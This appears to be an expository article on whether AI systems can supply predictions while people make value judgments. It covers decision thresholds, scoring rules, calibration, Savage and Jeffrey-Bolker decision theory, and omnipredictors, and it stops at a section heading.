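# Can prediction be separated from value judgment in AI systems?

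## What the separation claim says

The separation claim is that AI can supply predictions while people make all the value judgments. Many designs for AI systems, and many policies for their use, assume it. A prediction here is a probability, or a set of probabilities, assigned to what is or will be the case, including what would follow from an action. A value judgment is a judgment that one outcome, error or option is better, or matters more, than another. Hospitals and courts already use software in roughly this way, and some researchers hope to make very capable AI safe by building systems that only predict. The claim can mean several things, and most of its appeal comes from simple cases like the following one.

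### One prediction, two decisions

A patient may have a disease. The best available prediction puts the probability at 0.2, and treatment is optional. Doctors can go wrong by treating a healthy patient (a false positive) or by leaving a sick one untreated (a false negative). Write C_FP for the cost of needless treatment and C_FN for the cost of a missed case, each measured against the right decision for that patient, and p for the probability of disease. Treatment is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Waiting is a mistake only if the patient is sick, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Treatment is therefore the better choice when

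(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p shows that this happens when p is greater than

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The number t is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting.

Suppose two patients are each given a 0.2 probability of having a disease. The first thinks a missed case is nine times worse than needless treatment, so her threshold for treatment is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and she takes the treatment. If needless treatment counts as one unit of harm, her expected harm is 0.8 from treating and 1.8 from waiting. The second patient thinks the two errors are equally bad, so his threshold is 0.5, and he waits. His expected harm is 0.8 from treating and 0.2 from waiting. Both accept the same prediction, and neither has made a medical mistake. Their different values lead to different choices only because the diagnosis is uncertain. If it were certain,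 they would agree, since both want treatment when sick and neither wants it when healthy.

Elkan (2001) worked out this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, in a form that also allows for costs when the decision is right. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change the threshold. Elkan recommended training a system on the data as they stand and bringing in the costs afterwards, when computing decisions from its probabilities.

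The ADNEX model estimates, before an operation, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 10% threshold for advanced surgery is a common recommendation, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each cancer correctly operated on. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts nineteen times as much as a needless operation, compared with one and a half times at 40%. A woman with a predicted risk of 20% could therefore reasonably receive different advice in two hospitals using the same software.

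The formula also works backwards. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. That threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought of it that way.

The same is true of software defaults. In the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* divides classification into a statistical problem (what is the chance of rain?) and a decision problem (should I take an umbrella?). But the library's standard command for predicting one of two classes applies a fixed cut-off of 0.5 to the probability. Anyone who acts on its output unchanged is applying the same values as the patient who waited.

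### Utilities, losses and honest forecasts

Costs are a special case of something more general. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is to some agent. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the action, and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

In the medical example, C_FN is the utility a sick patient loses by going untreated, and C_FP is the utility a healthy patient loses by being treated. At its simplest, the separation claim is that a machine can fill in P and a person can fill in U.

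But developers get P by training a predictor to minimise a loss function. This function sets how bad each kind of error is, which sounds very much like a value judgment. The standard reply is to choose a loss that favours nothing except the true probability. Statisticians call a forecast-scoring method a proper scoring rule if reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome.

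Squared error is the usual example. If the forecast is q, the score is (q − 1)² when the event happens and q² when it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.2 for the disease scores 0.64 if the patient turns out to be sick and 0.04 if she is healthy. When the true probability is 0.2, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Shading the forecast down to 0.1 raises this to 0.17, and so does shading it up to 0.3. In general, if the true probability is p, the expected score is

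p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p. A small change to the rule destroys this property. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the expected score in this case would be 0.2 + 0.6q, and the best report would be zero. A system trained that way would learn to call the patient healthy for certain.

Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen in a share p of cases, but a calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. In the study that Van Calster and colleagues use for illustration, 434 of 894 women had malignant tumours, so a forecaster who gave every woman a probability of 0.49 would have been calibrated for that group but no help in deciding whom to operate on. Good ranking with poor calibration is worse for the separation claim, because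 patients can combine a model's output with their own view of how bad each kind of error would be only if that output is a calibrated probability. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the ranking of patients or any performance measure that depends only on ranking, but it would put even a woman at extreme risk below every sensible threshold.

### Four versions of the claim

People who hold that prediction and value come apart may have any of four things in mind.

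The content version is the claim that predictive statements contain no value judgments. "This tumour is malignant with probability 0.2" seems to support this, since surgeons with opposed values can check a run of such forecasts against the same pathology reports. "This policy will probably cause harm" is a more doubtful case, because two people might agree about every physical consequence of the policy and still disagree about whether it does harm.

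According to the component version, engineers can build a system whose world model (the part that predicts) and utility function are separate, so that someone can change one without changing the other. The treatment rule has this form if p comes from one program and the patient types in the cost ratio. A network trained to copy doctors' past decisions to treat or wait does not. Its weights mix whatever cost ratios those doctors had with the facts about the disease, and it has no separate input for changing the ratios. Such networks do not refute the component version, which only requires that a separable design be possible, but they do show that engineers have to build the separation in.

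The division-of-labour version holds that people and institutions can use machine predictions while making decisions according to their own values. *Man and machine* (2026) describes this arrangement in the courts. Software makes a prediction from such things as age, charges and criminal history, and a judge, who may also weigh other considerations, decides on bail, release or prison.

Finally, the motive version is that it is possible to make a predictor with no preferences about outcomes. The research organisation LawZero has adopted this as a design principle for a system called the Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues use a classifier as an example. In their view, it has no goal if it is trained only to fit the observations, but it has a preference if its makers give one class double weight. By Elkan's arithmetic, doubling the weight of the disease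 cases has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3, so the preference here is a cost ratio applied in training instead of at the threshold.

Each version of the claim can fail while others hold. A doctor's beliefs can't be separated from her preferences, so the component version fails for her. But her statement that the risk is 0.2 may still be free of value judgment, and her patients can use it for their own purposes. A gambler who badly wants one party to win an election can still make forecasts that serve readers who want the other party to win, as long as he earns more by being accurate. A planning robot with a removable utility function satisfies the component version, but the robot as a whole still pursues goals. Even a predictor with no preferences will give an answer that is hard to read as purely descriptive if it is asked whether a prison regime is cruel.

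The division of labour also depends on the user, so it can fail even when the predictor works properly. If a surgeon has a calibrated predictor with no preferences and a separate input for costs, but operates whenever the screen turns red, then whoever chose the threshold for red has made the value judgment. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that keeping preferences out of training requires users who then apply the optimal decision rule. Where they cannot, building the preferences in may work better.

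This independence is logical, but in practice the failures may well occur together. A predictor with preferences about the outcome has a reason to bias its forecasts, and if it does, its users may no longer be deciding by their own values.

### Where the assumption comes from

The oldest source is David Hume, who remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. On the usual reading, no description of the world entails, by itself, a conclusion about what to do. In the medical example, a probability of 0.2 can support either treatment or waiting, depending on how the harm of unnecessary treatment compares with the harm of failing to treat, and without that comparison it supports neither. Hume's point gives the separation claim only limited support, because it concerns what follows from purely descriptive premises. It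 does not address whether the descriptions people ask for are purely descriptive, or whether a machine can have beliefs without preferences.

Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber argued that scientists can work out which means would achieve a given end and what else those means would bring about, but that empirical science cannot establish which end to choose. Under the separation claim, predictive AI would have a similar role. Weber also accepted that values guide the choice of what to study, even in value-free science.

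Value-free science always allowed some values. Scientists prefer accurate theories to inaccurate ones and, other things being equal, simple theories to complicated ones. Philosophers call these values epistemic because they concern what makes a belief well supported. Moral and practical values concern what is good or useful for someone. In *From Model Performance to Claim*, Kou (2024) finds the language of both kinds in machine learning, where discussions of replicability focus on certainty, falsifiability and objectivity, and discussions of accountability focus on fairness and inclusivity. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give simplicity a technical form by tying good explanation to compression, the recovery of the data from a shorter description.

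The separation claim concerns moral and practical values, so it allows epistemic choices, such as a developer picking the simpler of two equally accurate models. Picking a model because it misses fewer cancers, even though it raises more false alarms, is a practical choice. The line between epistemic and practical choices is disputed. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting a hypothesis already involves judging how serious a mistake would be.

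In business and economics, the claim is best known from the work of Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb at the University of Toronto, who describe AI as a fall in the price of prediction. They define prediction as using information one has to generate information one lacks. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), they start from the expected-utility formula and ask how a decision maker comes to know the utilities, which textbooks usually take as given. They answer that someone has to work them out, which takes time and effort. They call this work judgment, and they assume that it needs human understanding and "is not a prediction problem".

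Their example is credit card fraud. The decision is easy if the bank knows whether a payment is fraudulent, but if it is unsure, it must also know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Elkan had earlier put illustrative numbers on this case. Refusing a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate, while approving it loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $50 payment only above about 23%. A fraud model can supply the probability, but somebody must decide or measure the $20 loss from annoying an honest customer.

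If judgment is the discovery of payoffs, a machine might learn to predict what people would discover, which would shift the economists' boundary between prediction and judgment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) concede this in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. They call judgment uniquely human "at the moment", and note that each time a person overrides the machine, it gains data from which it can learn. They expect rare events, privacy and workers unwilling to train their own replacements to slow the process. They also model a manager with limited attention, who does best to let the machine's prediction settle some decisions that her own input would have improved. She keeps the formal authority, but the machine has what they call "real authority", so the division of labour fails because the predictions are good and she uses her time sensibly.

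Agrawal's and Goldfarb's later remarks differ on whether machines could take over judgment. IRI's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a 2025 conversation with Agrawal, attributes to him the view that only people can weigh values and trade-offs. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview with the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb grants that a machine with enough data could in principle learn to predict judgment, though tastes change and there may never be enough data. He also warns that a company choosing an AI vendor hands the model's maker many decisions about what matters.

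Both views can be right, because predicting a value judgment is different from making one. If a system correctly predicts that a patient would consider a missed case nine times as bad as needless treatment, it has made another prediction, this time about her. If it then sets her treatment threshold at 0.1 without showing her the number, she has not made the decision, though her values may have shaped it.

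## Belief and desire in decision theory

The treatment rule takes a probability and a cost ratio and gives a decision. Decision theorists have also tried to infer a person's beliefs and values from her decisions. A single decision is not enough to identify them. A patient who puts her risk at 0.2 and thinks a missed case nine times as bad as needless treatment will take the treatment. So will a patient who puts the risk at 0.69 and thinks the two errors equally bad. For both, waiting has about 2.25 times the expected harm of treating. The question is whether we could distinguish these two patients from a complete record of their choices over every option they could face. This matters for the component version of the separation claim, because engineers often know a trained system mainly by what it does.

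### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known positive answer in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, states are ways the world might be that the agent can't control, such as rain or no rain. Outcomes are the things she cares about, such as a comfortable walk or a miserable wet one. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Going out without an umbrella, for example, assigns the comfortable walk to no rain and the wet one to rain. Savage assumed only that the agent has preferences between acts and that these obey certain axioms, without starting from any beliefs or desires.

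The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out six axioms. The agent can rank any two acts, and her rankings are transitive. When she compares two acts, she ignores the states in which both have the same outcome (the sure-thing principle). If she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it in every state that she thinks could occur (state neutrality). If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would still do so if the prize were different. The other two axioms are structural. She prefers at least one option to another, and she can divide events into pieces as improbable as she likes, for instance by imagining further coin tosses.

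Her bets then show what she believes. If she would rather win $100 if it rains than if a coin lands heads, she presumably thinks rain is more likely, and Savage defined believing this as having that preference. Comparisons with longer runs of tosses measure her probabilities more finely. For example, if she would rather bet on rain than on two heads in a row, but would rather bet on a single head than on rain, her probability of rain is between 1/4 and 1/2. Once her probabilities are known, her choices among gambles show how strongly she wants each outcome.

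Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy the axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and one utility function u apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she always prefers the act f with the higher value of

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)).

The choice of zero and unit for u is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Behaviour alone seems enough to separate belief from desire.

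### When money is worth less to the sick

But in Savage's formula the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs, and P is unique only under this assumption.

Suppose a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if she falls ill next year and one that pays $25 if she stays healthy, and that her utility is proportional to money for sums this small. Savage's method gives P(ill) × 100 = (1 − P(ill)) × 25, so her probability of illness is 0.2. But she might instead think illness has a probability of 0.5 and expect money to be worth only a quarter as much to her when she is too sick to enjoy it. The illness ticket is then worth 0.5 × 100 × 0.25 = 12.5 to her, and the health ticket is worth the same, 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. Her indifference could therefore reflect either a low probability of illness or a low value for money when ill, and more bets of the same kind can't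 determine which.

Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives the general argument in one line. Take any other probability function Q that gives every state some positive probability. Then

P(s) × u(x) = Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s) × u(x)]

and the part in square brackets is a utility that depends on the state. Both sides are equal for every outcome x and every state s, so the two descriptions predict the same choices everywhere. One could even describe all of Savage's agents as having identical beliefs, with every state equally probable, and put all the differences in their behaviour down to their values. Desires come out of this better than beliefs do. As Baccelli points out, the rescaling never changes how an agent ranks outcomes within a state, or her attitude to risk there.

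The woman with the tickets violates none of Savage's axioms. She prefers more money to less whether she is sick or healthy, and the size of the prize doesn't affect which event she would bet on. Other kinds of state-dependence are easier to detect. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987) is the source of a famous example. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and a decision theorist tries to infer from Mr Smith's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive.

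In one of the cases Baccelli (2015) considers in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Smith thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but her death would make him cautious, so that the utility of a sum x would fall from x to √x. He can bet on her death or on an event of probability 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. If the prize is 100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he appears to think her death is less likely than the event. If the prize is 9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, and his preference reverses. The reversal violates the axiom about prizes, so the theorist can at least tell that something is wrong.

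Baccelli also describes a political expert who believes a candidate will win but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She has no reason to bet anything on him, and on Savage's definitions she treats his victory as impossible.

The economist Jacques Drèze raised the problem in 1961. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that two currencies are enough to create it, without illness or grief. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen next year, and a trader is indifferent between receiving $100 if the rate is 100 and receiving $100 if it is 200. Her bets satisfy the axioms in either currency, but the probabilities they imply depend on which currency has a constant value for her. If dollars do, she thinks the two rates equally likely. If yen do, her probability for the rate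 of 100 is 2/3, because $100 is worth 10,000 yen at that rate and 20,000 yen at the other.

Traders who price options exploit this freedom. They use "risk-neutral" probabilities that overstate the chance of states in which money is scarce, so that they can treat a dollar as worth the same in every state.

Describing outcomes more fully, as "$100 while ill" and "$100 while healthy", makes state neutrality more reasonable. But Savage's agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, so the more detail the outcomes contain, the more nonsensical acts she has to rank, such as one that gives her "$100 while ill" in the state where she is healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a tension inside the theory.

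### Jeffrey's theory and its second split

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts by giving up the division into acts, states and outcomes. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965) they are all propositions, and the agent has both a probability and a desirability for each one she thinks possible. The desirability of a proposition X is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given X:

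V(X) = Σ P(Xᵢ | X) × V(Xᵢ).

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a swim with friends. How good the swim would be depends on how likely cramp is, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely it is to end in drowning. In the version of expected utility theory that Ethan Bolker axiomatised, every proposition divides further in this way, so there are no final outcomes whose value is independent of belief. A swimmer who learns that cramp is common will want the swim less, even though what she ultimately cares about has not changed.

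Some alignment researchers prefer Jeffrey's theory to Savage's because an AI system is part of the world it models. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that Savage's agent has no probabilities for her own acts and has to rank acts she considers impossible, such as controlling a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. Jeffrey's agent can assign a probability to "I will do this", as she does to any other proposition.

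The price is a less determinate split between belief and desire. Bolker proved that an agent whose preferences fit P and V also fits

P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, which makes V′ rise whenever V rises, so that the ranking stays the same. Second, cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the proposition that is certainly true, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. Third, cV(X) + d must be positive for every X the agent thinks possible, because probabilities can't be negative. The new desirabilities also obey Jeffrey's averaging formula. P and P × V both add up over propositions that exclude each other, and P′ and P′ × V′ are just weighted sums of those two quantities.

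Suppose an agent considers A and not-A equally likely, with V(A) = 1 and V(not-A) = −1, so V(T) = 0. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The factor cV + d is then 1.5 for A and 0.5 for not-A. All three conditions hold, as long as no finer possibility has a value of −2 or less.

| | P(A) | P(not-A) | V(A) | V(not-A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Transformed | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 | −2 |

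On the original description, the agent thinks A and not-A equally likely and cares equally about the gain and the loss. On the transformed one, she gives A a probability of 0.75 but cares three times as much about the loss as about the gain. Her preferences are the same under both, and T is still worth 0, since 0.75 × 0.67 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. If nothing she thinks possible has a value above 1 or below −1, c can be any number between −1 and 1, so her preferences fit every probability for A strictly between 0 and 1.

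The transformation multiplies the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same factor, so their relative likelihood is fixed. The likelihood of good news relative to bad news remains undetermined, and this is where an observer would most like to separate an agent's hopes from her forecasts.

Alignment researchers sometimes call the transformation Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after a geometric picture of it. Each proposition is drawn as an arrow from the origin, with its probability on the horizontal axis and its probability times its desirability on the vertical axis. The agent prefers propositions whose arrows have greater slopes. A is the arrow (0.5, 0.5) and not-A is (0.5, −0.5), and they add up to (1, 0), the arrow for T. The transformation moves A to (0.75, 0.5) and not-A to (0.25, −0.5). The arrows still add up to (1, 0) and their slopes keep the same order, and the preferences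 don't determine which direction is the true axis of probability.

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses the same axioms to argue that a rational agent needs no utility function over complete descriptions of the world. It can value events directly, provided that its valuations are consistent with one another. Such an agent would pose a difficulty for the component version, because its valuations of events would already include its beliefs, leaving no separate list of values to remove and replace.

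### Extra evidence

Jeffrey's theory determines an agent's beliefs less precisely than Savage's because it uses less evidence. Broome explains that Savage's agent must have preferences over gambles that attach any outcome to any state, even where no such connection could exist, whereas Jeffrey's agent keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what. The natural remedy is therefore to add another kind of evidence.

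The philosopher James Joyce would supplement the agent's preferences with her own judgments of which propositions are more likely. He sees no reason why reasonable conditions on preference alone should reveal a unique set of beliefs. In the worked case, one such judgment is enough, because if the agent says that A and not-A are equally likely, c has to be zero and the probabilities are fixed. Richard Bradley instead gets a unique split between belief and desire by extending the agent's preferences to conditional statements of the form "if X, then Y".

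Economists have mostly looked for further preferences. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, ask what the agent would choose if her probabilities were different. Their example is a football fan who can watch a match in an open stadium or at home on television. Before he hears any forecast, he may already know that he would go to the stadium only if the chance of rain were below 10%. If he then goes without hearing a forecast, we can combine this hypothetical choice with his actual one to infer that he thinks rain is less than 10% likely.

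Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, tie the agent's actual preferences to those she would have under a single hypothetical probability distribution. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, found that this does not guarantee unique probabilities, because the choice of hypothetical distribution is arbitrary. They found that Karni and Schmeidler's original approach does guarantee them. Whether real choices could ever be enough to determine unique probabilities is still disputed. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, derives a unique prior from choices among plans that depend on information the agent will receive later. Baccelli holds that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices.

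Asking for a probability seems simpler, but a report is also an act. Suppose the woman who thinks illness as likely as not has to pay a penalty equal to the squared error of her forecast q, and penalties matter a quarter as much to her when she is ill. She will minimise

0.5 × 0.25 × (q − 1)² + 0.5 × q²

and the best report is q = 0.2. A proper scoring rule makes honesty her best policy only if the score matters equally to her whatever happens.

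P would also be unique if utilities were unbounded both above and below, because any nonzero c would then make cV(X) + d negative for some proposition X. This doesn't help engineers much, since a program that stores utilities in a fixed number of bits has a highest and a lowest value.

Observed frequencies are more useful. If events like A happen half the time, 0.5 is calibrated and 0.75 is not. Kenneth Arrow thought that observation could not separate tastes from beliefs when values depend on the state, and he assumed objective probabilities in his work on insurance. This assumption can fail for a person, whose beliefs may not match the frequencies. An observer who assumes that an overconfident gambler has accurate beliefs will mistake his overconfidence for strange values. The same problem affects attempts to infer human values from behaviour. But anyone building a predictor wants accurate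 probabilities, so frequencies are the right standard for that purpose.

### A split in the design and a split in the description

Suppose two machines trade the woman's tickets. The optimist gives illness a probability of 0.2 and values money equally in sickness and in health. The pessimist gives illness a probability of 0.5 and values money a quarter as much in sickness as in health. They make identical trades at every price. Their owner, who values money equally in both states, then installs that utility function in both machines. The optimist's trades don't change, but the pessimist, which used to give up a $100 illness ticket for a $25 health ticket, now requires at least a $100 health ticket. If women like her fall ill half the time, only the pessimist now trades well for its owner.

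So the two machines differed even under the old values, when no trade could have revealed it. The non-uniqueness results therefore don't refute the component version, because a machine that stores its probabilities and utilities in separate places has a definite split between them, even if other descriptions also fit its choices. Conversely, an observer can describe a system's choices with a probability function and a utility function even if the system contains neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* says something similar about people, that the functions in Savage's theorem need not match an agent's actual beliefs and desires.

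The results show that good decisions alone cannot confirm that a network has separated beliefs from values. If engineers train a network with a part labelled "beliefs" and a part labelled "values", and reward it only for reproducing good decisions, the optimist's pair of settings and the pessimist's will score equally well. The part labelled "beliefs" may therefore hold the wrong probabilities, and the fault may appear only when somebody changes the values. Engineers can look for it earlier by trying several utility functions with the same probabilities. They can also prevent it by training the belief part separately on what happened to patients, with errors counted equally in every state, so that the frequency of illness fixes its probabilities before any utility function is attached.

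## Whether one predictor can serve every goal

If an engineer trains the belief part of a system separately, its probabilities must work with whatever utility function people attach to it later. True probabilities work with every utility function, which is the best technical argument for the component version of the separation claim. But real predictors are imperfect, so the training method affects which users end up with good decisions.

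### When the probabilities are true

Let x be everything the doctors know about a patient, and let y be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Let p*(x) be the true probability of illness given x. A user's loss function ℓ(y, a) gives the cost to her of action a when the outcome is y. If the probability of illness is p, her best action is the one that minimises

p × ℓ(1, a) + (1 − p) × ℓ(0, a).

We call this action k(p). For someone choosing between treating and waiting, k(p) is to treat when p is above her threshold. For someone whose loss is squared error, k(p) is to report p.

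Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, prove in a few lines that p* serves every user. Among patients with the same x, a share p*(x) are ill, so no action has a lower expected loss for them than k(p*(x)). This holds for every x, so it also holds for the average over all patients. No rule, however complicated, can beat a user who looks up p*(x) and applies k. Since k depends on her loss function and not on the data, a new user with new values needs no retraining. (The proof assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes.)

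One number per patient is enough here only because there are two possible outcomes. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a retailer who sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price that changes daily. Her best stock is the amount that demand will exceed with a probability equal to the wholesale price in dollars. At 20 cents she wants enough that demand exceeds it only 20% of the time, and at 80 cents she wants much less. She can work out both amounts from a forecast of the whole distribution of demand, but neither from a forecast of the average. For many families of loss functions, a fairly short list of summary numbers works nearly as well as the whole distribution.

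### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, with true risks of illness of 0.05 and 0.35. A model gives everyone a probability of 0.2. It is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the people who get that forecast are ill. A user with a treatment threshold of 0.1 treats everyone, and a user with a threshold of 0.3 treats no one, although both should treat only the high-risk group.

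For a user with threshold t, we can set the loss from a needless treatment at t and the loss from a missed case at 1 − t, the ratio that makes t the right threshold. The user at 0.1 then loses an average of 0.08 per patient by relying on the model, compared with 0.055 if she treated only the high-risk group. For the user at 0.3, the corresponding losses are 0.14 and 0.115. A user at 0.5 loses nothing extra by relying on the model, because she would treat neither group even if she knew the true risks. The model's failure to distinguish the groups harms only users whose thresholds lie between 0.05 and 0.35.

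Calibration still gives these users two guarantees, which Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* as "no surprises" and "no regrets". Someone who trusts a calibrated forecast suffers, on average, exactly the loss she expects, and she couldn't do better by converting the same numbers into actions differently. The user at 0.1 expects to lose 0.08 per patient, and on average she does. She can't reduce that loss by reinterpreting the forecast of 0.2, because it doesn't show which group the patient belongs to.

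When a model is miscalibrated, the harm again depends on the user. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, consider forecasts of 0.4 for events that happen 20% of the time and 0.6 for events that happen 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between forecast and frequency, here 0.2. Recalibration wouldn't change the decisions of someone who acts when the probability is above 0.5, but someone with a threshold of 0.3 would stop acting on the forecasts of 0.4. Hu and Wu therefore propose the calibration decision loss, which is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from recalibration. It is at most twice the expected calibration error and can be as small as the square of that error.

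Gopalan and colleagues found that, in general, this quantity cannot be estimated from a finite sample. Estimating it becomes manageable if we consider only recalibrations that preserve the order of the forecasts. A standard method called pool adjacent violators then produces a single recalibration that is nearly as good as any other of that kind for every proper loss. So engineers can largely correct the calibration of forecasts without knowing who will use them, but supplying the missing information about patients is harder.

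### Omnipredictors

Learning p* exactly would give us such a predictor, but this is usually out of reach. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) show that the worst-served user does nearly as well as she could with p* only if the predictor is close to p* on average. Without strong assumptions, the average distance from p* shrinks very slowly as data grows. With ten measured features and a true risk that varies smoothly with them, the guaranteed error shrinks no faster than the twelfth root of the sample size grows, so halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data.

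An omnipredictor has an easier target. It only has to match the best rule in some stated comparison class. Formally, let L be a class of loss functions, C a class of rules that choose actions from x, and δ an error allowance. A predictor f is an omnipredictor for L and C if, for every loss ℓ in L, there is a conversion k such that

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ.

The predictor f on the left is the same for every loss, while the rule c on the right may be chosen separately for each loss, with full knowledge of it.

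Gopalan and colleagues obtained omnipredictors from multicalibration, a fairness standard that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 to protect groups that a model might misjudge. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated overall and within each of many overlapping groups. In the 2021 version, engineers sort patients into cells and give everyone in a cell the same forecast, which equals the cell's rate of illness. Within a cell, no rule in C may be noticeably correlated with who is ill.

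The model that gives everyone 0.2 has one cell. A rule that equals 1 for the high-risk group and 0 for the low-risk group has a covariance with illness of 0.5 × 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.075, so the model fails the test. The algorithm splits the cell along this rule and gives each part its own rate, 0.05 or 0.35. It repeats the process until it finds no more correlated rules. Here one split is enough, and it lowers the expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.1375. The search needs only a learning procedure that finds a rule slightly better than guessing whenever some rule in C is clearly better than guessing.

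To see why the result serves many users, we can compare an omnipredictor's user with a rival who applies some rule c from the comparison class. In a cell where a share p of patients are ill, we can replace the rival's varied actions with two averages, one among the ill and one among the healthy. If the loss is convex in the action, meaning that the loss from an average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses, this can't make her worse off. But c is almost uncorrelated with illness inside the cell, so her two averages are nearly the same, and she would do about as well with a single action for the whole cell. The best single action for a group in which a share p are ill is k(p), which the omnipredictor's user already takes. Adding up the cells, the rival can't beat that user by more than a small amount.

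The argument covers the choice between treating and waiting because we can describe an action as a probability of treatment, and the expected loss changes linearly with that probability.

### Three limits of the guarantee

The 2021 result covers only convex losses that don't change too sharply with the action, and Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration for C can fail users with non-convex losses. The definition also requires total loss to be a sum over individuals, which excludes a hospital that must rank its patients for ten beds. Someone who weighs errors differently for the old and the young needs an extended version, in which the predictor is multicalibrated for every combination of age group and rule.

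Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found another method, which also handles non-convex losses. They imagine a simulated world where outcomes follow the predictor's own probabilities. The predictor is perfect in that world, so people who act on its predictions have an expected loss no higher than they would under any rival rule. If the expected losses of both the users and the rival rules are nearly the same in the real world as in the simulated one, the users do nearly as well as any rival in the real world too. Calibration ensures that the users' losses are close, and multiaccuracy does the same for the rivals' losses. Multiaccuracy requires the predictor's errors to be uncorrelated with a set of tests over the whole population, though not within each cell. Wider classes of losses need more demanding tests.

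The comparison class C matters even more. If C contains only "treat everyone" and "treat no one", the model that gives everyone 0.2 is a perfect omnipredictor, because neither rule treats the two groups differently. Whoever chooses C therefore decides which differences between patients the predictor has to reflect.

An omnipredictor's error allowance, δ, applies to the average loss over the population and is the same for every user, whatever her stakes. Suppose a disease strikes one person in 200 and a missed case counts as a loss of 1, the highest possible. Treating nobody then gives an average loss of 0.005 per person. Decisions based on an omnipredictor with δ = 0.01 could therefore leave every sick person untreated and still meet the guarantee.

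### The price in data and the link with fairness

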